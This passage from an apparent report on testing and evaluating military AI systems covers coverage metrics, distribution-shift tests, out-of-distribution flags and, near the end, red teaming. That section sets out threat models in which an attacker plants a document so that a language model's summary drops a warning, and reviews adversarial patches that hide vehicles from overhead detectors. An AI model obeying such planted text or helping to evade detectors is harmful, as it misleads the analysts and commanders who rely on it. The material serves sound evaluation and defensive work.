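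These results depend on how programmers write ordinary software. A fault usually sits in a particular piece of code, and the program fails every time the right conditions send it there, so one test of those conditions is enough to reveal the fault. As Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out, a learned model instead adjusts its internal numbers through repeated examples, so how often a combination appears in the training data matters, as well as whether it appears. The detector may find one lorry on snow at dusk and miss the next because of a shadow that none of the ten factors describes.

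It is therefore doubtful that equivalence classes apply to such a model, or that six factors are always enough. Kuhn and colleagues themselves called for many more studies of other kinds of software. There appears to be no comparable study of how many factors it takes to trigger a failure in image recognisers or language models. Such a study would be difficult because investigators can rarely tell which features of an image caused a miss.

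### Comparing test conditions with training data

Researchers at Virginia Tech and NIST have adapted the method to learned models by comparing two data sets with each other. If *A*ₜ is the set of *t*-way combinations that appear in data set *A*, and *B*ₜ is the same for data set *B*, the set difference is

*SD*ₜ(*A*, *B*) = |*A*ₜ \ *B*ₜ| / |*A*ₜ|

This is the share of *A*'s combinations that never appear in *B*. When *A* is the data from a new region and *B* is the training data, a value of 0 means the training data contains all of the new region's combinations, and a value of 1 means it contains none.

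*Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proposed the measure and applied it to a model that decides whether a satellite image contains an aircraft. The researchers used two sets of images, 21,151 from southern California and 10,849 from northern California. According to Kuhn's *Assured Autonomy*, a presentation to the US nuclear regulator, they described each image by 12 features and divided each feature into three ranges. A model trained on the larger southern set did worse on northern images, but a model trained on the smaller northern set did not do worse on southern ones.

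The set difference may explain the result. About 12% of the northern set's pairs were absent from the southern set, but only 2% of the southern set's pairs were absent from the northern one. The northern set had fewer images, but they were more varied relative to the task that followed. An agency moving a detector to a new theatre could make this comparison before labelling any images there, if it can measure the features and has access to the training data. But California is only one case, and the researchers found the explanation after seeing the result.

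In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits, then tested it on 10,000 digits rotated by each of several angles. They described every image by four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink the image contains, and the image's position on a map that a second network made of the images. An image counted as "covered" if the training data contained all six pairs of its factor values.

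| Rotation | Share of images covered | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 98% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 83% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 68% | 21% | 9% |

The network did worse on the uncovered images at every angle, so missing pairs do help testers find difficult inputs. But when the digits were on their sides, more than two-thirds of the images were covered, meaning they contained only familiar pairs, and the network still misread about four in five of those. The four factors did not describe rotation well enough to reflect how much the images had changed.

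The correlation between coverage and error also depends on the choice of factors, and it disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the map position. In the California case, the useful warning was the share of the new region's pairs that were missing from training. For the digits, that share stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%, but the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily. Evaluators cannot yet convert a set difference into an expected loss of accuracy.

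Testers can check by experiment which factors belong on the list, as Lanus and Freeman describe in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*.

Testers build one test set that contains every combination of operating conditions. They then train a series of models, each on data that lack one combination, and check whether each model does worse on test images with the missing combination. In aircraft detection from satellite images, the resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both missed aircraft and false alarms. Season affected only misses, and the camera's maximum tilt affected neither. The method requires many rounds of training, so a government that buys a finished model needs the supplier's help to use the method.

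Filling the gaps with new training data has had mixed results. Lanus and Freeman report that a model improved more when researchers added a few images chosen by set difference than when they added the same number at random. In the digit experiment, however, further training on uncovered images alone did not improve the model at rotations of 60° or more. Cody and his co-authors suggest that those images were edge cases, and that training on edge cases alone may not raise average accuracy.

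### Counting repetitions

The set difference treats a pair that appears once in the training data the same as one that appears 5,000 times. Lanus and colleagues (2025) measure how often each combination appears and how unevenly the data are spread. In a pilot on one public data set with several older learning algorithms, uneven data sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it. Standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict which would happen, and adding data did not always remove the effect. An evaluator who finds few snow images in the training data therefore has a reason to test on snow, but cannot predict the result from the count. *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues, 2026) describes comparing such frequencies as promising for building data sets and validating models.

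Repeating a question in different forms also helps testers cover the possible inputs to a language model. *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changes a model's answer. Four options have 24 possible orders. The study used six reorderings, which together place any three options in every possible relative order, and tested them on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. At least one reordering changed the model's answer to 21% of the marketing questions and 98% of the algebra questions. The marketing result is more striking because the model had answered 88% of those questions correctly in their original order.

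On the four subjects where the researchers also tried all 23 reorderings, the six reorderings found between 78% and 100% as many unstable questions as the full set. But the model sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with order. The researchers conclude that tests of this kind may need to repeat each prompt. The same design would suit the staff officer's model, whose summary should not depend on the order of the reports in the folder. Ten reports can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, so testers would have to choose which orders to try.

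### Coverage inside the network

Another approach measures what happens inside the model. In conventional safety-critical software, testers record which statements and decisions in the code have run. This tells them little about a neural network, which runs much the same code on every image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, therefore counted neurons, the network's small calculating units:

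neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

At an activation threshold of 0.75, a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. A natural inference was that the remaining neurons might produce untested behaviour, and that inputs chosen to activate them would reveal more errors.

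Later studies gave little support to that conclusion. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong and colleagues, 2019) found that neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with one standard measure of resistance to attack. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that searches guided by coverage are less effective than those that use the model's own gradients, which show how small changes to an input alter the output. It also found that retraining on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects uncovered by the coverage-guided search, so the two searches find some different faults. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises further criticism, including a finding by Harel-Canada and colleagues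 that considering neuron coverage led to fewer useful test inputs.

Cody and his co-authors present their digit results as a rebuttal of one such critic, who had found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs. But they measured coverage of combinations of four descriptive factors, including the correct digit, whereas the critic was writing about activity inside the network. The rebuttal is therefore only partly convincing, since coverage of inputs can be informative even if coverage of neurons is not.

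The results for language models are similar. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied several coverage measures to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new, whether or not the model got them wrong. Ren and colleagues call the measures "largely a placebo" for revealing adversarial errors. The measures were better at judging whether a test set was varied, giving the expected result in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another.

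Surprise adequacy compares a network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training data. Its inventors thought earlier measures too coarse to capture subtle behaviour, according to *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). In one version, testers take an image that the model labels as a lorry and find the training lorry with the most similar activity. The distance between these two is *a*, and the distance from that training lorry to the nearest training example of any other class is *b*. The surprise is *a*/*b*, so a high value means the image is far from known lorries relative to the gap between classes. Testers can divide the range of surprise into bands and count how many their test set reaches.

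Measuring surprise can help testers decide which images to label first. But if a bus produces the same internal activity as a lorry, the model will mislabel it and its surprise will still be low. Testers also need access to the training data and the model's internal values to calculate surprise.

### Failures between the test points

Even a well-chosen list of conditions leaves gaps between the tested points. Suppose the detector misses 5% of vehicles from 1,000 metres and 7% from 2,000 metres. An engineer would ordinarily estimate that it misses about 6% from 1,500 metres. Designed experiments rely on this kind of interpolation. Statisticians choose a small number of conditions and fit a smooth curve through the results.

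The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) challenges that assumption for learned models. Interpolation is safe when the response is continuous and testers can bound how fast it changes. If the miss rate changes by at most *L* per metre and the test altitudes are *h* metres apart, the miss rate at any altitude between them is within *Lh*/2 of the rate at the nearest tested altitude. For a learned model, *L* may be very large, and testers seldom know it. Denser testing soon becomes impractical because halving the spacing in all ten factors multiplies the number of grid points by about 1,000.

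The guidebook contrasts learned models with physical systems. An aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, but engineers know from physics where to expect the change and can test around it. For most learned models, no theory predicts where sudden changes will occur. The limits of acceptable performance may recur throughout the range of conditions instead of lying at its edges, so testing boundary values is much less useful. Small differences in the input can matter so much that testers may be unable to reproduce a failure in the field.

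The Department of Defense concludes in its guidebook that average and worst-case performance usually need to be assessed separately and may need different methods. A designed experiment may work for the average, because the detector's miss rate over hundreds of images may well vary smoothly with altitude even if its answer on a single image flips when one shadow moves. For the worst case, the guidebook recommends running tests in sequence, using each result to choose the next input and deliberately searching for failures between the planned test points. If bad failures remain, designers can add a monitor that switches to a simpler fallback.

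This argument weakens the case for covering arrays as proof of safety, since they too consist of isolated points. They are still useful, because a pair on which the detector already does badly is a sensible place to start a search.

### What a coverage figure supports

The statement "the tests achieved 100% pair coverage" means that every pair on a particular list appeared in the tests at least once. Readers need the list to interpret the figure. If the programme office merges the detector's four levels per factor into two, the number of pairs falls from 720 to 180, and the same images will probably cover a larger share of them. If it removes haze from the list, the figure no longer reflects any gaps involving haze. An agency that compares two suppliers should therefore set the factors and levels itself.

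Knowing which combinations of conditions were not tested is often more useful to a commander than a high score, because a percentage alone does not show where direct evidence is missing. If no test included snow at dusk, the programme office can run that test, remove the combination from the operating envelope or knowingly accept the risk.

Coverage measures which conditions were tested, not how often the system failed. A detector could miss every vehicle in a test set that has 100% coverage. Coverage also leaves out factors that nobody listed, which include most of an enemy's inventions. For an agent, a list of starting conditions omits the inputs that the agent gathers through its own actions.

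A useful report on the detector might state that each of the 720 pairs appeared in at least 29 images and that the miss rate exceeded the limit for 14 pairs, all involving snow. It might also state that the tests included no thermal images and no vehicles under white sheets.

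## Experiments with inputs unlike the training data

A coverage table lists the conditions that the tests left out, but doesn't show how well the system would do in them. Testers can find out with a shift test, in which they keep the task the same, change one condition, and compare the results with those on unchanged inputs. For the vehicle detector, the condition might be the weather, sensor, region, season or camouflage. For the staff officer's language model, it might be the language, format or length of the reports, or the phrasing of the question.

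### Two early benchmarks

The simplest way to change only one condition is to alter existing test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, did this to ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) sets out the usual summary score, the mean corruption error. If *E*(*c*, *s*) is a model's error rate under corruption *c* at strength *s*, and *A*(*c*, *s*) is the error rate of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, the score is

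mCE = (1/15) Σ_c [Σ_s *E*(*c*, *s*) / Σ_s *A*(*c*, *s*)]

A model can score well on corrupted images simply by being more accurate on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compared relative robustness, meaning how much accuracy a model loses when images are corrupted. This loss had barely changed between AlexNet and the later, more accurate ResNets.

Artificial corruptions may not resemble the changes a system encounters in use. *WILDS* (2020) instead collects ten data sets with real changes in conditions. In one of them, a model sorts satellite images into 62 categories of building and land use. The researchers trained a model on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, then tested it on images of places absent from its training data, taken in the same years and from 2016 to 2018. They trained a second model on the same number of images, half of them from 2013 to 2018.

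| Test images | Model trained on 2002–2013 | Model trained on both periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2013, average | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| 2016–2018, average | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| 2017 only, average | 48.1% | 54.3% |
| 2016–2018, worst region | 32.3% | 48.6% |

The second model is there because a drop in accuracy can have two causes. The model may lack experience of recent images, or recent images may be harder for any model. Let *a*₀ be the first model's accuracy on the older images, *a*₁ its accuracy on the recent ones, and *b*₁ the second model's accuracy on the recent ones. Then

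*a*₀ − *a*₁ = (*a*₀ − *b*₁) + (*b*₁ − *a*₁)

The first bracket estimates the effect of difficulty, which averages 2.3 points, and the second estimates the effect of unfamiliarity, which averages 4.4 points. Together they make up the average drop of 6.7 points. The estimate for unfamiliarity may be too low, because the second model had to learn both periods from the same number of images.

The first model's worst region was Africa, where its accuracy fell from 69.1% on the older images to 32.3% on the recent ones. The second model averaged 48.6% in its worst region, so unfamiliarity accounts for at least 16 points of that 37-point drop. Africa was one of the two best regions on the older images, so a test that changed only the region would not have revealed the problem. The number of training images would not have predicted it either, because Oceania also had few and the model did better there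 than anywhere else on the recent images. An agency that plans to use a detector in a new region next year should therefore test the changes in region and date together.

### Overhead images and military vehicles

Simulators let testers change the weather and nothing else. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, a team that included researchers from the US Department of Defense and the US Military Academy, photographed a virtual city from a simulated drone. They trained one model on 1,000 clear images and five others on 1,000 images each, dominated by rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of a model's boxes that are right) with recall *R* (the share of objects it finds):

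F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The clear-weather model scored 0.68 on new clear images, but 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on three sets of images with mixed weather. On the hardest set, where it scored 0.15, the five models trained on bad weather scored 0.31 or 0.32. Training on bad weather therefore recovered about 0.17 of the 0.53 that the clear-weather model had lost. The rest of the loss may reflect how hard the images were, although none of the five models had trained on the full mixture.

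Other tests increase a corruption step by step. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found that four object detectors lost accuracy steadily as the corruption of ordinary photographs grew. *AegisBench* (2026) tests person detectors on aerial search-and-rescue images, with corruptions modelled on the conditions of particular disasters. It reports the relative drop in recall, (clean − corrupted) / clean. This allows comparison between detectors with different recall on clean images, but a fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 40% to 30% both count as a 25% drop, so users need the original figures too.

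MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends plotting performance against the size of the change in the inputs and favouring models whose performance declines gradually. The curve can help a programme office set the operating envelope. For example, if the vehicle detector's recall falls below the required 90% when visibility drops under two kilometres, the office can exclude use in thicker haze.

Camouflage is harder to test because few labelled photographs of camouflaged vehicles exist. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, mostly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles, then retrained it with altered copies of the training images. They laid black bars over some copies and used an image-editing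 model called Qwen to add camouflage to others. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the detector identifies the vehicle type and places a box around the vehicle.

| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars added | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
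| With generated camouflage added | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

Training on images with generated camouflage recovered 13 of the 30 points lost. Training with crude black bars instead recovered about six, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles. Neither method helped with multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface more than its outline and which Qwen reproduced poorly. The apparent drop in scores on that camouflage may be due to chance, because the test had only 69 images and scores varied between training runs.

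Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles were plainly visible and the hard part was telling one type from another. The figures therefore do not give a miss rate for a detector that looks down from a drone.

### Synthetic images as test data

Stein and colleagues generated images for training but tested on real ones. For very rare conditions, testers may have to generate the test images too. Testing on synthetic images has been studied much less than training on them, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers.

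Experiments with inputs unlike the training data can reveal failures that tests on real data miss. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) examined how well a detector finds people in the dark. On real photographs, its performance hardly changed with the light level, but fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the test set were very dimly lit. The researchers then took 500 brightly lit people and darkened each image in steps, imitating the noise a camera sensor produces in low light. As the light fell to a hundredth of its starting level, mean average precision fell from 30 to 10 or less, and at the lowest light levels the detector found nobody.

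Pais and colleagues also checked the synthetic images against real ones. They darkened bright images to match real dark images of people of similar size, and the detector scored about the same on both, except when scoring required very precise boxes. Dimming every pixel without imitating the noise gave a poorer match. But this check was possible only at light levels where real photographs existed. The check also adjusted the camera's gain to suit the darkness, which the step-by-step test did not, so the detector might do better than that test suggests when the camera compensates for low light.

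Tests on fully simulated scenes can give misleading results even when the scenes look realistic. In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition*, Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a Dutch road junction in a game engine and compared a vehicle detector's average precision on real and simulated images.

| Condition | Real images | Simulated images |
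|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Day, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Night, dry | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 |

In the real images, darkness alone reduced performance only a little, and the large drop came with rain at night. A tester with only the simulation would instead conclude that darkness causes the drop and that rain makes no difference. The real figures are uncertain too, because each comes from 60 frames of one 15-minute video.

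Labels caused further differences in the results when Fokkinga and colleagues compared real street scenes with virtual copies. The people who labelled the real images had skipped some partly hidden cars, so correct detections of those cars counted as false alarms. The simulator labelled every car, including some that a person could hardly see, which increased the number of misses.

The choice of threshold also affects how closely results on synthetic images match results on real ones. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested a disease classifier on 16,761 real images and the same number of generated ones. A threshold-free measure of how well the classifier ranked the images differed by less than 1% between the two sets. Precision and F1, which depend on a threshold, differed by roughly two to three and a half percentage points.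 Choosing the threshold on real images nearly halved the gap in F1. An agency that tests its detector on synthetic snow should therefore set the operators' threshold on real images where it can.

Testers also cannot rely on standard measures of image quality to pick good synthetic images. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026) added generated images to the training data of six data sets and found that such measures did not reliably indicate whether the images would help a detector. A better check is to simulate some conditions for which real images exist and see whether the detector's scores on the real and simulated images rise and fall together. Testers still need a further argument for trusting the simulation in other conditions.

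### Shift tests for language models

Testers can rarely tell which texts are unfamiliar to a commercial language model, because they have not seen its training data. They can still change one feature of the input and measure the effect. In two such tests from earlier sections, reordering the answer options changed an older model's answers to most multiple-choice algebra questions, and small changes in wording greatly altered the chance of a harmful reply.

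WILDS, which used a much smaller language model for its text tasks, shows how average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on some groups. The model correctly classified 92.2% of online comments as toxic or harmless, but only 56.0% in its worst group. Groups were defined by a comment's true label and the religion, sex or other identity it mentioned. In online reviews, however, several shifts between product categories and between years led to only modest drops in accuracy.

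To test how rewording affects the staff officer's model, evaluators could have several people rephrase each question and discard any version that changes its meaning. They should also run the original question repeatedly as a baseline, since the model's answers vary even when the wording doesn't. If the model drops a caveat in 4% of the repeated runs and 10% of the reworded ones (invented figures), rewording accounts for six of those ten percentage points.

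To test a language that was rare in the training text, evaluators could translate a folder of English reports into it and use the original list of facts and caveats as the oracle. A second translator should check that the translation preserves the caveats. Evaluators could then run the reports through a program that translates them back into English before the model reads them. If the summaries improve, the model has trouble reading the language, and the translation program is a practical remedy.

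Testing the effect of length requires similar care, because a longer folder may also come with a harder question. Evaluators could keep the same ten relevant reports and add 10, 100 and then 1,000 irrelevant ones, moving the report with the crucial caveat between the beginning, middle and end. They could then plot how often the system keeps the caveat against folder length, which would be the equivalent of the detector's visibility curve. They should also test a long folder in the rare language, because two changes together can harm performance when one alone does not, as the African satellite images showed.

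### Detecting unfamiliar inputs in use

Shift tests take place before fielding, but operators also need to know when an input is unlike the training data. An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold. One possible score is 1 minus the vehicle detector's highest confidence for any detection in the image. This is easy to calculate, but it would flag every empty field because there is no vehicle to detect. Another possible score is the distance between the network's internal activity on the image and its activity on training images, as in the surprise measure described earlier.

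Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms. How useful a flag is also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If they make up a share *π* of all inputs, and the program flags a share *d* of them and a share *a* of the familiar ones, the share of flags that are correct is

*πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*a*]

In an invented example, a program receives 10,000 images each day. At a low threshold, it flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. Raising the threshold lowers these rates to 60% and 0.5%.

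| Situation | Unfamiliar images | Correct flags | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, low threshold | 100 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Ordinary day, high threshold | 100 | 60 | 40 | about 50 | 55% |
| First snow, low threshold | 4,000 | 3,600 | 400 | 300 | 92% |

On an ordinary day at the low threshold, more than five in six flags are false, and analysts may soon ignore them. After the first snow, nearly all the flags are correct, but analysts would have to inspect 3,900 images, and another 400 unfamiliar images would go unflagged.

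Testers can measure *a* on ordinary images, which are plentiful. They can measure *d* only for the kinds of unfamiliar input they have collected, and it may be much lower for others. Ngu and colleagues tried a related method on conditions for which they had not tuned it. Their program used each model's training data to learn rules for spotting that model's mistakes, such as that a pedestrian's box should not overlap a vehicle's. It then discarded suspicious boxes in the mixed-weather images.

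On the hardest set, the rules raised the clear-weather model's precision from 0.16 to 0.54 and lowered its recall from 0.14 to 0.13. For every 100 objects, wrong boxes fell from about 74 to 11 and correct boxes from 14 to 13. But the rules could not restore the 86 objects the model had missed. The rules changed none of the reported scores for the models trained on rain, fog or leaves, even though between 39% and 60% of those models' boxes were wrong.

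### Abstention in language models

A language model can decline to answer an unfamiliar question, which researchers call abstention. As with a threshold, there is a trade-off, because the model invents answers if it abstains too rarely and is of little use if it abstains too often.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. In its autumn 2026 tests, models guessed on 4% to 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly.

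An agency cannot predict the number of wrong answers from these rates alone. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, one model answers 90 correctly and guesses on 60% of the other ten, while a second answers 40 correctly and guesses on 10% of the other 60. Each gives six wrong answers, but the first is far more useful. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero and no correct answers. An agency comparing models therefore needs the share of correct answers as well as the guessing rate.

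The staff officer's model also works from a folder of reports, not from memory. Evaluators could remove the one report that contains the answer and check whether the model's output states that the remaining reports do not settle the question. They should report the results separately for each language and document type. A 2021 paper by Jones and others, which WILDS cites, found that letting a classifier abstain when its confidence is low can make its performance on minority groups even worse. This can happen if the model gives wrong answers about those groups with high confidence and so abstains on the wrong cases.

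### Shifts that nobody tested

All these results depend on which shifts the testers chose. In the experiments on four object detectors, corruptions designed to disrupt shapes generally reduced performance more than ones that imitated ordinary losses of image quality. A programme office could make the same detector look robust or fragile by choosing between the two kinds of corruption. The WILDS researchers deliberately left out data sets with small performance drops, so their figures are not typical of real-world shifts in general.

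Success on one kind of shift may not carry over to another. Using a separate benchmark, ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against deliberate attacks gave substantial protection against common perturbations, even though attackers had already learned to bypass it. A model can therefore withstand ordinary disturbances and still be vulnerable to inputs that an opponent designs.

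Each argument for extending results to untested shifts has gaps. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data. This would justify choosing the model that does best on ordinary images, but that model may still not be good enough in snow. The correlation also has exceptions, such as a family of detectors cited by Hofmeijer and colleagues that did best on familiar images but comparatively poorly on unfamiliar ones.

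Another argument is that a system should cope with new data that are close to data it has already handled. This argument depends on a measure of distance that predicts errors, and visual similarity may not predict them. By the measure Ngu and colleagues used, the fog training images were especially far from the mixed-weather test images, yet the model trained on fog images beat the model trained on clear-weather images on all three test sets.

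Testers can also search the data they already have for groups on which the model performs poorly. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) describes a way to do this without any images from the new conditions. The method can show that a model is brittle, but it misses weaknesses that do not appear in old data. In the older satellite images, a search by region would have identified Europe as the weakest region and missed Africa.

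Whatever method they use, evaluators must choose which shifts to test, and they should base that choice on evidence about what is likely to change. MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises them to use intelligence reports and expert knowledge to pick realistic shifts, such as a new sensor or a threat missing from the training data. It also says they may reasonably accept lower accuracy when the shift is large. For the detector, the programme office might require 90% recall in light snow and 70% under a newly reported camouflage net, and commanders would need to know both figures.

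## Tests in which people or programs attack the system

In a shift test, the testers decide beforehand which condition to change, but an opponent will keep changing things until the system fails. Evaluators imitate such an opponent by red teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the system fail. *AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats red teaming as one part of ordinary test and evaluation, with a third party doing the red teaming. The results depend heavily on who attacks, what they know and how long they try.

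### Threat models

A threat model sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and number of attempts. Threat models for the two example systems might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| | Vehicle detector | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Hide a lorry from a drone | Make a summary leave out a warning |
| **Knowledge** | The public model that the developers started from, but not their own training images | The name of the commercial model, but not the agency's standing instructions |
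| **Access** | Can paint or cover its own vehicles, but cannot touch the drone | Can leave a document where analysts will collect it, but cannot enter the network |
| **Attempts** | 500 rehearsals against a similar detector, then one journey | 10,000 rehearsals on a purchased copy, then one document |

An agency can limit how many queries its own system accepts, but this does not limit how often attackers can practice on a copy. A government that buys a widely sold language model should assume that its opponents have bought it too.

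Attackers, like evaluators, may have white-box or only black-box access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides the black-box case according to whether the attacker sees the probabilities behind each output. Testers often give attackers full knowledge of the system because this makes the test harder and because secrets may leak. They can repeat the attack with less information to find out how much secrecy helps. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, plans to do this in its current red-teaming programme, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

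A threat model should also include easier attacks, such as ordinary ones on software and networks. An enemy who can break into the server has little need to fool the AI with a pattern on a lorry's roof. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, warns that these ordinary attacks may be a larger risk than attacks aimed at the AI itself.

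### Why the number of attempts matters

The arithmetic behind the zero-failure bound also applies to attacks. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a *p* = 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. Whether a 0.1% success rate is a small risk or a near certainty therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

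A single success rate also doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. Suppose 0.1% of attacks succeed against each of two language models. With the first model, each attack has a 0.1% chance of success on every task. With the second, attacks succeed 10% of the time on one task in 100 and never on the others. After 1,000 attempts on each task, attackers will have succeeded at least once on about 63% of the first model's tasks and 1% of the second's. Real attackers' chances can also change between attempts, because they learn from each failure or run out of ideas.

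Evaluators should report attackers' success as a curve showing the share of tasks or targets they have broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. The horizontal axis could instead show money, computer time or expert hours.

### Printed patterns and image recognisers

Most physical attacks on image recognisers use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that a program has designed to make the model miss or mislabel an object. Researchers usually score a patch by the share of video frames in which it works. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) stresses the need for a baseline measured in the same conditions without the patch. If a detector misses 60% of patched lorries at long range and 55% of bare ones (invented figures), the patch accounts for only five percentage points. A plain sheet of the same size is a second useful control, because a patch that works no better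 than the sheet adds little to the threat.

The closest test for a drone-based detector is in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* by Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), mostly from the research organisation RAND. They filmed a Jeep driving around a desert property, with and without adversarial patches in the scene, and tried the patches on four versions of one detector. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) placed patches on a car's roof or on the ground around it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes ground-level tests of 30 kinds of patch with a phone camera.

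| Test | Distance | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | Mostly 400 feet (about 120 metres) up | 22 videos, with bright sun, glare, dust and trees | Attacks "entirely ineffective" |
| Woo and Lee | About 40 and 60 metres up | Outdoors, patch on the roof | Detector's score for the car fell to 20–34% of its normal level |
| *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* | 3, 6 and 9 metres | 540 frames, five light levels, many angles | Detector's average precision rose from 60% close up to 85% at nine metres |

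Distance probably explains part of the disagreement. With the same camera, a car seen from 120 metres covers about a ninth as many pixels as one seen from 40 metres, and the fine detail of a pattern disappears first. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reviews several other overhead tests, and in one of them the effect also weakened with distance. But the studies in the table also used different detectors and patches, so they cannot isolate the effect of height. At shorter range on the ground, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a detector did not detect volunteers wearing patches.

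Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the threat to overhead detectors may be overstated. They acknowledge that some of their evaluations were qualitative and that they did not vary the settings systematically. None of their four detectors was well suited to the site, which made the test harder for both attacker and defender.

The attackers in Woo and Lee's tests knew everything about the detector, so the results are closer to a worst case. In digital images, patches around the car worked best and cut the detector's score by 85.5% on average. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better because it stayed in view, so an evaluator who tested only on a computer would have misjudged which patch was more effective outdoors.

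The conditions in which the system will operate determine which of these results matters. A surveillance drone that stays at 120 metres may be fairly safe from a patch that would fool a weapon approaching the same lorry. Testers should therefore attack the detector at every distance from which it will make decisions.

### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA (2019) explained that it began Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected against only specific, pre-defined attacks. On the programme's summary page, *GARD*, DARPA says it aims to develop defences against broad categories of attack, and criticises common measures of robustness as simplistic and perhaps irrelevant to security.

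GARD's main public products are tools and data, including Armory, a testbed in which researchers run defences against known attacks and can alter the scenarios (DARPA, 2021), and a collection of photographs of printed patches. *APRICOT* (2019), which introduced the photographs, reports that the patches could fool the detectors they were designed for and, in some cases, other detectors. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* quotes a DARPA official who said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and given some tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. These products help testers, but they do not include a failure rate for any fielded military system.

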